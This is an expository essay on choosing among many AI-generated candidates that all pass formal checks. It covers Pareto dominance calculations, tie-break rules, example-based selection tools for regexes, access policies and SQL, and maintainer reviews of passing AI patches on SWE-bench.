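# Choosing among many AI-generated options that all pass every formal check

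## What is left to decide when every candidate passes

People who ask an AI system for a program, a floor plan or a proof usually state some requirements and check the result against them. When working results are rare, people stop at the first one they find. But AI systems can now return dozens or thousands of results for a single request, and often many of them meet every stated requirement. Someone still has to choose one, and the requirements can't help because every remaining option satisfies them.

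A candidate is one of the generated options, and the specification is the set of written requirements it must satisfy. A formal check is a test with a fixed procedure and a pass or fail result, such as a test suite that runs a program on known inputs, a proof checker that goes through a proof line by line, or a building-code rule that sets a minimum corridor width. The passing set contains the candidates that pass every formal check, and a tie-break is whatever selects one of them once the specification gives no further grounds for choosing. Formal checks cover only what someone has turned into a procedure, so a candidate can pass them all and still break a requirement that the specification states in ordinary words.

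The problem is older than AI. Students in a University of Washington computer science course learn that many designs, perhaps an unlimited number, can satisfy at least a program's functional requirements. But people who write programs by hand seldom face this choice, because they tend to stop at the first design that works, which economists call satisficing.

### Why working candidates became cheap

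*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the success of code generation to splitting the work between a model, which searches for candidate programs by statistical pattern matching, and a separate compiler, type checker or test suite, which checks them without having to find the solution. Fields without such an independent check cannot split the work this way.

Extra attempts also add less time than one might expect. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, from memory. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) explains that this fetching tends to take longer than the arithmetic when a single person is using the model. A chip that works on eight attempts at once can use each fetch for all eight, so they take little longer than one. In the paper's simplified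 analysis, this holds until the number of simultaneous attempts reaches the ratio of the chip's computing speed to its memory speed, about 295 for Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. Real systems have delays that this analysis leaves out, but in the paper's measurements a model with 7 billion parameters that made eight attempts at each programming task still ran 1.3 to 5.9 times faster than a 32-billion-parameter relative that made one. After tests had sorted the attempts, the small model essentially matched the large one on one of four benchmarks and beat it on the other three.

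By 2025, users of ordinary tools faced this choice. The OpenAI forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* includes the company's announcement that its coding agent, Codex, can return several solutions to one task for the user to pick from. When the developer Manton Reece (2025) first tried the feature, he remarked that nobody would ask a human assistant to code the same thing twice and keep the better version.

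Choosing among programs has not become easier as quickly as generating them. In the experiments of *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), a model wrote programs and test suites over several rounds, and the selection step ran every program on every suite, so doubling the rounds quadrupled the runs. By about ten rounds, the computing burden of selection on 64 processor cores had begun to exceed that of generating everything on eight graphics chips. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes a similar limit for people. Someone has to review AI-written code, so the speed of review sets the pace however many agents run in parallel.

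Reviewers look for much more than passing tests. In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison lists sixteen qualities of good code. The code should work, and its developers should have evidence that it does. It should also solve the right problem, handle errors predictably, stay simple, come with tests and suitable documentation, and leave room for later changes. The other eight qualities include security, accessibility and maintainability. A test suite provides evidence of the first two or three, but the reviewer still has to assess most of the others.

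### Three plans

Suppose a specification requires that a small building cost at most 100 units and that its main room get at least 4 hours of daylight a day. Plans A, B and C all pass. Plan A costs 90 and gets 6 hours, plan B costs 80 and gets 5, and plan C costs 95 and gets 5.

Plan C can be dropped because it costs more than A and gets less light, and it costs more than B for the same light. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2005) uses this standard definition for database searches. A and B both dominate C, and we can see this without working out how much daylight is worth. But this assumes, though the specification never says so, that cheaper is still better below 100 units and more light is still better above 4 hours. A client whose grant lapses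 if unspent may not care about saving more money, and one who plans to hang watercolors in the room may not want more light.

Neither A nor B dominates the other. A has an extra hour of light and B is 10 units cheaper, so they are in conflict, meaning each is better on some criterion. To choose, the client needs a trade-off rule, which states how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another. A is better if the client values the extra hour at more than 10 units, B is better if they value it at less, and the two tie at exactly 10. A range can be enough, since a client who is sure only that the hour is worth between 12 and 20 units has in effect chosen A. Checking the plans against the specification can't reveal this value, because it depends on what the client wants. Some philosophers doubt that such a rate always exists, because certain values may be incommensurable, meaning they lack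 a common scale.

### Why generating more does not produce a winner

Generating more plans is unlikely to produce one that is best on both criteria if the two are independent, meaning that a plan's cost gives no information about its daylight. A plan D at 75 units with 7 hours of light would settle the choice, because it would be cheaper and brighter than all the others. But among 1,000 random plans, the cheapest has one chance in 1,000 of also being the brightest, and among a million plans the chance is one in a million.

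What usually remains is a group of undominated candidates, each of which loses to no other on all counts. Under independence, and with no repeated values, its expected size takes only a few lines to work out. Line the 1,000 plans up from cheapest to most expensive. Only a plan ahead in the line can dominate a given plan, because every plan behind it costs more. So the plan in position i is undominated exactly when it has more daylight than all the plans ahead of it. Daylight has nothing to do with position, so each of the first i plans is equally likely to be the brightest of them, and the chance that it is the i-th is 1/i. Adding up the chances gives

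1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5.

With a third criterion, say noise, the same argument applies again. The plan in position i now has to be undominated on daylight and noise among the first i plans. By the previous result, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i of those plans meet that condition. Each plan is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability for the plan in position i is that sum divided by i. Adding these probabilities over all positions gives an average of about 29 undominated plans. Godfrey and colleagues give the general formula, which repeats this step for each new criterion.

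Increasing the number of plans from 1,000 to a million raises the expected number of survivors on two criteria from 7.5 to 14.4. The client gets better options, since nearly every survivor from the first thousand would lose to some plan in the million, but also has about twice as many to choose from. The specification's thresholds don't narrow the choice either, because setting separate limits on cost and daylight leaves the two as independent as they were.

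Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the number of surviving plans can fall or rise. Fewer survive if some plans are better all round or if many share the same values. More survive when the criteria conflict, as they often do. Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013), in *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions*, give the example of hotels, where decent quality and an attractive location always come at a high price. They modeled this by removing random points that were too good on all criteria together. With two criteria, each running from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), they kept only the points whose two values add up to at least 1. Their formula and that of Godfrey and colleagues give the following expected numbers of undominated candidates out of 1,000.

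| Number of criteria | Independent criteria | Opposed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 29 | 242 |
| 4 | 76 | 496 |
| 5 | 157 | 717 |

The right-hand column shows the mildest case in Shang and Kitsuregawa's model. In the most severe case, all 1,000 candidates survive. Daylight and cost are probably closer to the right-hand column than to the other, since windows cost money.

With enough criteria, dominance stops removing candidates, even when the criteria are independent. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) puts the turning point at about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, or 20 criteria for 1,000 candidates. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The chance that one candidate beats another on all 20 criteria is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million, and 1,000 candidates form 999,000 ordered pairs, so on average fewer than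 one candidate is removed. If Willison's sixteen qualities were independent and all mattered, more than 980 of 1,000 programs would remain undominated.

### Four situations that look alike

Conflict is only one reason several candidates may pass. In three other situations, an observer would see the same list of passing options.

The check may have missed a defect. Suppose the cost script left out plan B's foundations, and B really costs 105. B should have failed, and asking the client to choose between A and B would be a mistake, since B is over budget whichever they prefer. The remedy is a better check. Galanti and colleagues call the programming version a test-discrimination failure, in which the tests do not separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They distinguish it from generation failure, where no candidate is correct, and aggregation failure, where the selection rule picks the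 wrong candidate even though a correct one exists. When a model had to write its own tests, weak discrimination was the main obstacle on BigCodeBench, one of their four benchmarks, and generating more candidates would have helped little.

The request may also have had several readings. "Four hours of daylight" could mean in June or in December, at the window or at the desk. A plan may satisfy one reading and fail another even if the check correctly tested the reading its writer had in mind. Only the person who made the request can say which reading they meant, and the quickest way to ask is probably to show them a plan that satisfies one but not the other.

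Sometimes the candidates are equivalent for the purpose, such as two mirror-image plans for a site where left and right make no difference. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* credits the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with distinguishing choosing, which is deciding on the basis of reasons, from picking, which is what people do when they are indifferent between the options. Picking is the right response here, and further study is a waste. But equivalence depends on the purpose. If a delivery van can only reach the east side, the mirror-image plans are no longer equivalent.

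Resolving the conflict between A and B requires a trade-off rule or a person with the authority to decide without one. People easily confuse conflict with equivalence because neither has a clear winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) labels the two separately, and its analysis suggests a way to tell them apart by changing the weights. Giving daylight more weight can settle a conflict, but two candidates with identical scores on every criterion stay tied whatever the weights.

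When the candidates are programs, another way to sort the cases is to run them on many inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. If there is such an input, either one program has a defect, the request didn't specify what should happen for that input, or nobody cares about the difference. If the search finds none, then as far as anyone can tell the programs differ only in qualities such as simplicity or documentation, and the case is a conflict or an equivalence. A large passing set may well contain all four situations.

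### What can break the tie

The possible tie-breaks are few:

- A further test checks something that the earlier ones did not.
- Human judgment means that a person compares the candidates and answers for the choice.
- Fieldwork, or site-based qualitative research, means observation, interviews and visits in the place where people will use the thing, to learn what the measured criteria leave out.
- A score reduces each candidate to one number and takes the highest, though in a large batch the top one may owe its place to an error in the score.
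- A default rule, which someone fixes beforehand, takes the cheapest, say, or the first to arrive.
- A lottery gives every remaining candidate a chance.

Further tests and fieldwork are ways to look for new reasons to prefer one option. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) discusses cases where the known reasons don't single out an option. It distinguishes picking, randomizing, deferring and judging, each of which may suit different circumstances.

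Public purchasing has long had to deal with exact ties. When the lowest bids are equal in all respects, the US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Equal low bids* (2026) gives the contract first to small businesses that are also labor surplus area concerns, then to other small businesses, then to anyone else. If a tie remains, the agency draws lots before at least three witnesses.

SmallGovCon's *GAO Allows Contracting Officer Discretion to Act as Tie-Breaker* describes a case that went differently. Two vendors had quoted the same price to rent vehicles to the government, and the request for quotes contained no procedure for ties. The agency chose the vendor with the newer cars, and the US Government Accountability Office, which reviews such disputes, let the decision stand. Preferring newer cars is sensible, but the agency had not told bidders in the request that model year would break a tie.

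Software that generates many candidates also has to contain a rule for choosing among those that pass, whether or not its users know about it. In the main experiments of Galanti and colleagues, when several programs passed the visible tests, the system chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token, roughly the one whose text was most likely under the model. That is a workable default for a benchmark that scores only correctness, but there is no particular reason to expect it to select a program that a colleague can maintain.

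## Regular expressions and access rules: several readings of one request

A programmer asks for a function that removes duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers and keeps the rest in order. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another returns 1, 3, 5, because it drops every number that occurs more than once. Both follow the request. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use this example in a collection of ambiguous requests built from 1,304 programming tasks. They count a request as ambiguous only if two plausible readings give different outputs for at least one input. Showing someone both outputs for such an input can resolve the ambiguity, because even a person who can't read either program can say which output they wanted.

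Ordinary tests often don't include a case that separates two readings of a request. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 tasks, each with one question left open and two reference programs that answer it differently. Three models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that told the two programs apart. When Mitsui had a model review the requests for ambiguities, it found the open question in all 30 reviews but listed a median of seven points per review, so someone would still have to work out which points mattered.

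### Judging examples instead of patterns

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool around such distinguishing examples. They call it PICK, for Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout. A user describes what they need in ordinary words, a language model writes several formal versions, and the user judges concrete examples until one version or none is left. The tool has versions for three formal languages:

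- A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern `\d{2}:\d{2}` matches two digits, a colon and two more digits, so it accepts 09:30 but also 99:99.
- A formula in linear temporal logic describes how a system may behave over time, for instance that whenever a red light is on, a blue light is on then or later.
- An access-control policy states who may do what to which resource, such as who may grade an assignment that a student has submitted.

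In all three languages, a candidate defines a set of strings, behaviors or permitted requests. For two candidates A and B, software can compute what A includes and B leaves out, and the reverse, then pick an example from either difference. If both differences are empty, the candidates are equivalent.

PICK usually starts with about four candidates. They can come from different models, repeated requests to one model, or small changes to a single answer. The tool groups equivalent candidates because no example could tell them apart, but it keeps every version so that the user can later choose the shortest or clearest. It then shows two examples at a time for which the remaining candidates give different results, and the user accepts each example, rejects it or marks it as unsure.

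When the user accepts an example, the candidates that match it get an upvote and the others get a downvote. When the user rejects an example, the candidates that match it get a downvote, but the others get no upvote, since Prasad and colleagues didn't want a candidate to win merely because its rivals had failed. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. The last candidate left also needs at least one upvote before the tool selects it.

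Prasad and colleagues describe a request for "Unix filepaths", the strings that say where a file is on a computer. The model returned four patterns, R1 to R4. The table gives each pattern's running totals of upvotes and downvotes, in that order.

| Round | Example | User's decision | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | accept | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 1 | `../a/` | accept | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
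| 2 | `/a` | accept | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| 2 | `//` | reject | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |

R1 and R4 match `/a/a`, while R2 and R4 match `../a/`. R3 matches neither, so it is eliminated after the first round. (The paper's commentary says that R1 and R2 fail to match `../a/`, but the scores in its table show that it should say R1 and R3.) In the second round, `/a` eliminates R2. The user rejects `//`, which only R1 matches, so R1 is eliminated and R4 wins with three upvotes. On Linux, `//` is a valid name for the top-level directory, so this rejection reflects what the user wants from the pattern, not a fact about file paths. The tool keeps scoring eliminated patterns because the user may change an earlier answer and bring one back.

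If one downvote were enough to eliminate a pattern, the tool would have returned R4 after two judgments instead of four. The extra judgments give some protection against errors. Suppose the user had rejected `/a/a` by mistake and then accepted `../a/`. A threshold of one would have eliminated R1, R3 and R4, and the tool would have returned R2, the wrong pattern. With a threshold of two, R4 would still be a candidate. In early trials with a threshold of one, many participants eliminated every candidate. The share who did so fell noticeably when Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold. The tool lowers the threshold when two patterns differ on fewer than two examples. For instance, `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string.

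### Choosing with and without examples

Prasad and colleagues tested whether this works better than reading the candidates. They recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All participants in the regex study had some experience with programming and regexes, and they worked on four problems with four candidates each. Each of the three groups had 50 people. One group chose directly from the list, one judged examples with the list in view, and one judged examples without it. For these studies, the tool required four upvotes to select a candidate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

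| Problem | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b, with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The gains on words and dates are large and statistically significant for both groups that judged examples (p < 0.001). The difference on variable names could easily be due to chance. On times, the group that saw only examples did significantly better than the group that saw only the list (p = 0.024), although the paper's text reports no significant difference there. That result would not remain significant after a standard correction for the study's twelve comparisons of this kind. Adding the list to the examples made no significant difference on any problem.

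The words problem shows how an example can help. Nineteen of the 50 people who worked from the list alone chose a pattern that looks right but matches only words of even length. The word "aba" exposes the mistake, and a person can judge it just by checking that its second letter is b. Experience didn't help much, since none of the 13 people in that group who said they regularly used or wrote regexes got both the words and the dates right.

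The access-control study again had three groups of 50 people. For each of three policies, a model wrote a version that the researchers checked and treated as correct. They then altered it to make one version that permitted more, one that permitted less, and one that permitted more in some cases and less in others. On the accounting policy, 40% of people chose correctly with the list only, 66% with examples and the list, and 70% with examples only. Both gains over the list only were significant. On the grading policy, the figures were 46%, 68% and 66%, and only the gain from 46% to 68% was significant. On the technology policy, they were 46%, 60% and 64%, and neither gain was significant. The groups that saw examples did better on all three policies, but the evidence is weaker than for the two regex problems.

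The temporal logic experiment compared novices with people trained in the logic, who had written formulas themselves in two earlier studies. Those formulas, including the wrong ones, became the candidates. The novices, 50 people with no assumed knowledge of the logic, judged sequences of colored lights. Over three problems they reached the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people. Participants who reached the correct formula needed a median of 8 judgments with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine.

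Most of that advantage comes from a single problem, where the red light had to be on in exactly one state. On the rule that a blue light must accompany or follow a red one, the novices' odds of being right were about half those of the trained people in one study and about two-thirds in the other, though neither difference was significant (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)*). The two groups also did different tasks, and finding a correct formula among candidates is easier than writing one. So the study is good evidence that people who can't read a formula can still select one, but much weaker evidence that they do as well as people who can read it.

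All of these studies used descriptions meant to be clear, each with a fixed right answer, and Prasad and colleagues told the regex participants to follow the specification rather than their intuition. The results therefore measure how well people notice when a candidate departs from a clear description. Prasad and colleagues left out badly worded requests, partly because they couldn't say what a right answer to one would be. Whether PICK helps people discover what they meant by a vague request is still an open question, and arguably the more important one. It will remain a question even with better models, because a request for "a regex for dates" doesn't specify the order of day and month.

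### When no candidate is right

The dates problem asked for valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy, and none of its four candidates was correct. Of the 50 people who chose from the list, 32 chose a wrong pattern, five were unsure, and only 13 said that none was right. Six people chose a pattern that requires a two-digit year instead of the requested four digits. Nineteen chose the longest pattern, which looks careful because it treats long and short months separately. But it has them reversed, so it accepts April 31 and rejects January 31. It also rejects February 29 in every year. Anyone who knows the calendar could see the problem from the string 04/31/2026. With examples, 70% and 66% of participants eliminated all four patterns.

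A score, a default rule or a lottery would have returned one of the four candidates, which is a serious weakness if the formal checks have missed a defect that all four share. PICK can return nothing. An empty result likely means that no candidate fits, the user has misjudged an example, or the user's wishes are inconsistent. The user can check their earlier answers for mistakes. If there are none, they can reword the request, and PICK immediately applies the old answers to the new candidates.

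An empty result doesn't prove that every candidate was wrong, however. In the access-control study, a correct policy was always available, yet people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every policy. Prasad and colleagues report this only as an observation because they hadn't planned the comparison. People who misjudge examples tend to eliminate every candidate. That was the right answer on the dates problem, so some of the 70% probably reached it by misjudging examples.

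Accepting a wrong candidate can do more harm than wrongly eliminating all of them, which only means having to try again. An error in a date pattern may go unnoticed until a customer tries to enter January 31, and a wrong access policy may give the wrong people access to documents for months before anyone notices.

### Where a correct rule belongs

An AI-generated access rule can also be correct in itself without settling where it belongs among the existing rules. Routers use access lists to decide which traffic to let through, and they apply the first rule that matches. A new rule may therefore behave differently at the top of the list than at the bottom. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) measured how often rules in real lists overlap. At a large cloud provider, 69 of 237 lists had overlapping rules, and 48 of those had more than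 20 overlaps. Of 11,088 lists on a university campus, 37.7% contained overlapping rules that prescribed different actions. The figure falls to about 18.6% after excluding pairs in which one rule falls entirely within the scope of the other, such as an exception to a general ban.

Their method finds the existing rules that overlap with the new one, takes the middle rule, and shows the user a piece of traffic whose handling depends on whether the new rule goes above or below that one. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions. If the new rule overlaps with 20 others, there are 21 possible positions, and five questions are enough. But the search never rechecks an answer, so one mistake can put the rule in the wrong place, whereas PICK waits for a second downvote. The prototype is at an early stage and offers only the top and bottom positions.

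Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, deal with mistaken answers in a third way. Their system, APEL, chooses among candidate queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It gives each query a probability. An answer that contradicts a query doesn't eliminate the query but lowers its probability, by an amount that depends on the person's estimated reliability.

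One question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible query returns the first names that appear among both cat owners and dog owners. In a tiny database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, that query returns Alice, although neither student has both pets. Eleven non-programmers judged cases like this for 240 questions, and APEL found the correct query 75% of the time, the same rate as the database experts who had originally labeled the questions. The language model's first choice was correct 59% of the time.

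### What the method needs

PICK can only select a reading that at least one candidate expresses, and asking one model repeatedly may not produce the intended one. Mitsui describes research by Richter and Papadakis, who found that a model tends to stick to one interpretation of an underspecified request. Yang and colleagues found more variety, and models in their study often wrote programs that behaved differently for the same ambiguous request. According to Mitsui's summary of their data, two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs and two from different models on 57%. This suggests asking several models where possible.

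Mitsui's own method works even when the candidates all agree. A model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only there, and it keeps an input only if the two programs give different outputs when run. With each of two models, the method found an input on which the reference programs gave different outputs for 37 of the 40 tasks. Once someone chooses between the two outputs, the input and the chosen output become a permanent test in the specification. Models given a record of such a choice wrote programs that produced the chosen output for that input in all 210 trials. Mitsui evaluated only the records, not how people would work with them.

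The examples also have to be easy to judge. Access requests are easy because each consists of a person, an action, a resource and a few attributes, however long the policy is. SQL outputs are harder because a person has to compare them with the database, which is partly why Prasad and colleagues left SQL out. APEL's participants had trouble when the answer required much calculation, even though the databases were small. The example that best separates the candidates may not be the most natural one. The date 10-10-2012 might separate two patterns well, but it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, as 22-04-2012 does. PICK therefore also uses examples that the language model suggests.

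The other requirement is a formal language in which software can compute the differences between candidates. Regexes and temporal logic meet this requirement, and so do access-control policies if the software assumes a limit on the number of people and resources. For SQL, no procedure can decide in every case whether one query's results always include another's, so APEL runs queries on random databases and treats two queries as equivalent if they return the same results on a thousand of them.

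In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) make a similar compromise for assertions, which are statements about what Java code should do. In one of their examples, two formal versions of the same sentence differ only when a program inserts an empty value into a list, and a test generator finds that case. In their experiments, a program that already knew the right answer stood in for the user, so the results don't show how well people would judge such cases. No procedure can always decide whether two programs behave alike, so a search for an input that distinguishes two candidate programs or software patches may stop before finding one that exists.

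## Software patches that all pass the tests

A patch edits an existing program to fix a bug or add a feature. In open-source projects, a contributor submits the patch as a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge it into the main code. Software can compute every difference between two regular expressions, but it usually has only a finite set of tests for comparing two patches, and several patches may pass all of them.

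SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, uses tests to grade patches written by AI agents. Each task starts from a problem that a person once fixed. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. Its patch counts as a solution, however it is written, if it passes both the tests that came with the human fix and the tests that the code already passed before the fix.

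*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two patches that no test of the program's output can tell apart. The task is to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the program. When a warning has several lines, one patch sends the whole message through the helper. The other, which Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote, sends only the first line through the helper and writes the rest directly to standard error. The output is the same now, but if someone later changes the helper to write to a file, the second patch will send only the first line of each of these warnings to the file, and the rest will still go to standard error.

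Passing patches can also contain plain defects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too thin to catch an incomplete fix. Other tests were too strict and rejected correct patches over details the task never mentioned. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputes the grade in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, but in only 1.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark with handwritten checks. The number of defects among passing patches therefore depends heavily on who wrote the tests and for what purpose.

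### What maintainers made of passing patches

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Going by METR's sample sizes, 265 had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed. METR included the failed patches to check whether the grader often rejects good work, and found that it had done so for only one of the 27 issues those patches covered.

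The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any, which made the review more lenient than a real one. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

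METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted by maintainers scores 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grade, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps imply that about 58% of an average model's patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. That is about 59% of the human rate, which leaves about four in ten passing patches below the human standard. METR's own summary puts this share at roughly half.

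The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- Code quality: the patch was verbose, say, or ignored the project's conventions.
- Breakage: it damaged other parts of the code.
- Core functionality: it did not resolve the issue, or it had bugs.

The last two are defects that the tests missed, and better tests could remove such patches before anyone has to choose. A rejection for quality is different, because the patch may do everything the issue asked for. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed with only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that respect.

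METR does not conclude that these models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each patch was a single attempt without feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark, one agent setup and 95 of the 500 tasks, most of them small (the human patches changed about 17 lines on average). It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated grade, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

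### Measurements on newer models

The most recent model in METR's study dates from 2025. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, covers later models. For each task, maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. *FrontierCode 2.0* scores patches against these criteria rather than through blind review of each patch. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others add to a weighted score. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%.

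The criteria cover much of what METR's maintainers complained about. Lu and colleagues describe a first version of the benchmark in which the grader can check that a patch touches only the files it needs to, and a language model compares the code with the project's conventions. The proper use of `LOG_WARNING` is a blocker, so the two patches in that example no longer both pass. This turns a maintainer's preference into a formal check, but it takes a lot of time, since the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, and it works only for preferences that they thought to write down.

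The 45.5% score suggests that even strong recent models often miss unstated requirements. It does not mean that maintainers would reject 54.5% of passing patches, because the average includes patches that don't work at all, the tasks are deliberately hard, and a working patch can lose points for faults that would not stop a merge. Someone would have to repeat the blind review to find out whether METR's gap has narrowed.

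### How steady is a maintainer's judgment?

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about 15 of 47 patches that their own projects had already merged. They also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches, accepted or not, averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more. Since the maintainers rejected 32%, at least half of the rejected patches must have scored 80% or more. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about finishing touches.

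Some of it may come from changed standards or the missing automatic checks, and some from one maintainer being stricter than another. METR's design can't separate these causes because each patch went to a single reviewer. A maintainer who remembered an old patch would know that the project had accepted it, which could have had the opposite effect.

The sample is also small. With 32 acceptances out of 47, a standard 95% interval for the acceptance rate is about 54% to 80%, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. Redoing the adjustment with the ends of that interval gives a gap of about 15 to 30 points, so the 24-point figure is only a rough estimate.

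Dividing by 68% also assumes that reviewers err only by rejecting good patches. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and, by mistake, 10% of bad ones. If a share *q* of the passing AI patches is good, the reviewers accept 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) of them. Setting this equal to the observed 0.40 gives *q* = 0.52, whereas METR's method gives 0.59. The 10% is invented, but if reviewers accept any bad patches, METR's adjustment overstates the share of AI patches that are good.

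For someone choosing among several patches, the noise matters more than the exact gap. Reviewers this strict would request changes to about three of ten equally good patches. The other seven would look better, though a second reviewer might well sort the ten differently. A merge also doesn't prove that a patch was the best available. Cognition found that solutions from the original projects often mishandled subtle cases, and in 80% of its tasks the reference solution now differs from the one the project merged.

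Outside a blind study, reviewers' decisions also depend on who wrote the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how likely they were to accept a change that had passed the automatic checks without requesting more explanation from its author. When the change only added tests, 79.5% said they were likely to accept it from a human and 61.5% from an AI. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had closed and marked as low-quality AI work. In most cases the maintainers left no comment or review, and in some the only stated reason was that the code looked AI-generated.

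Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed merged code in 182 repositories. Code from AI agents needed about as much maintenance overall as human code, but significantly more of that maintenance was corrective, and the agents' code introduced more security weaknesses. However, these average differences between human and agent code don't help anyone choose between two patches that both came from agents.

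### How software picks one patch

Reviewers have limited time, so a system that generates twenty patches for a bug usually shows a person only one. The simplest selection rules compare the text of the patches. One rule groups identical patches and takes the largest group, assuming that separate attempts are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. Another takes the shortest patch, which is less likely to contain stray edits. A system can also ask an LLM judge, a language model that compares the candidates. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode grouped programs by behavior, running them on generated inputs and putting those that gave the same outputs together.

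Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, compared many such rules on the same sets of patches. The patches came from six systems for SWE-bench Verified, seven systems for a multilingual version of that benchmark, and ten attempts by one model for Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. The table shows how many bugs each rule solved, meaning the patch it returned passed the benchmark's tests.

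| Selection rule | Verified (500 bugs) | Multilingual (300) | Defects4J (371) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 388 | 212 | 47 |
| Shortest patch | 382 | 209 | 62 |
| Largest group of identical patches | 384 | 217 | 74 |
| Largest group, after regression tests | 392 | 222 | 84 |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 396 | 214 | 74 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 | 219 | 73 |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 | 87 |

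On Verified, both the shortest-patch rule and the vote did slightly worse than chance. The vote probably did poorly because different systems seldom write exactly the same patch, so many groups contain only one patch. The rules did better on Defects4J, where a random choice was usually wrong. A perfect selector would have solved 443 bugs on Verified and 263 on the multilingual set, because no candidate was correct for the remaining bugs.

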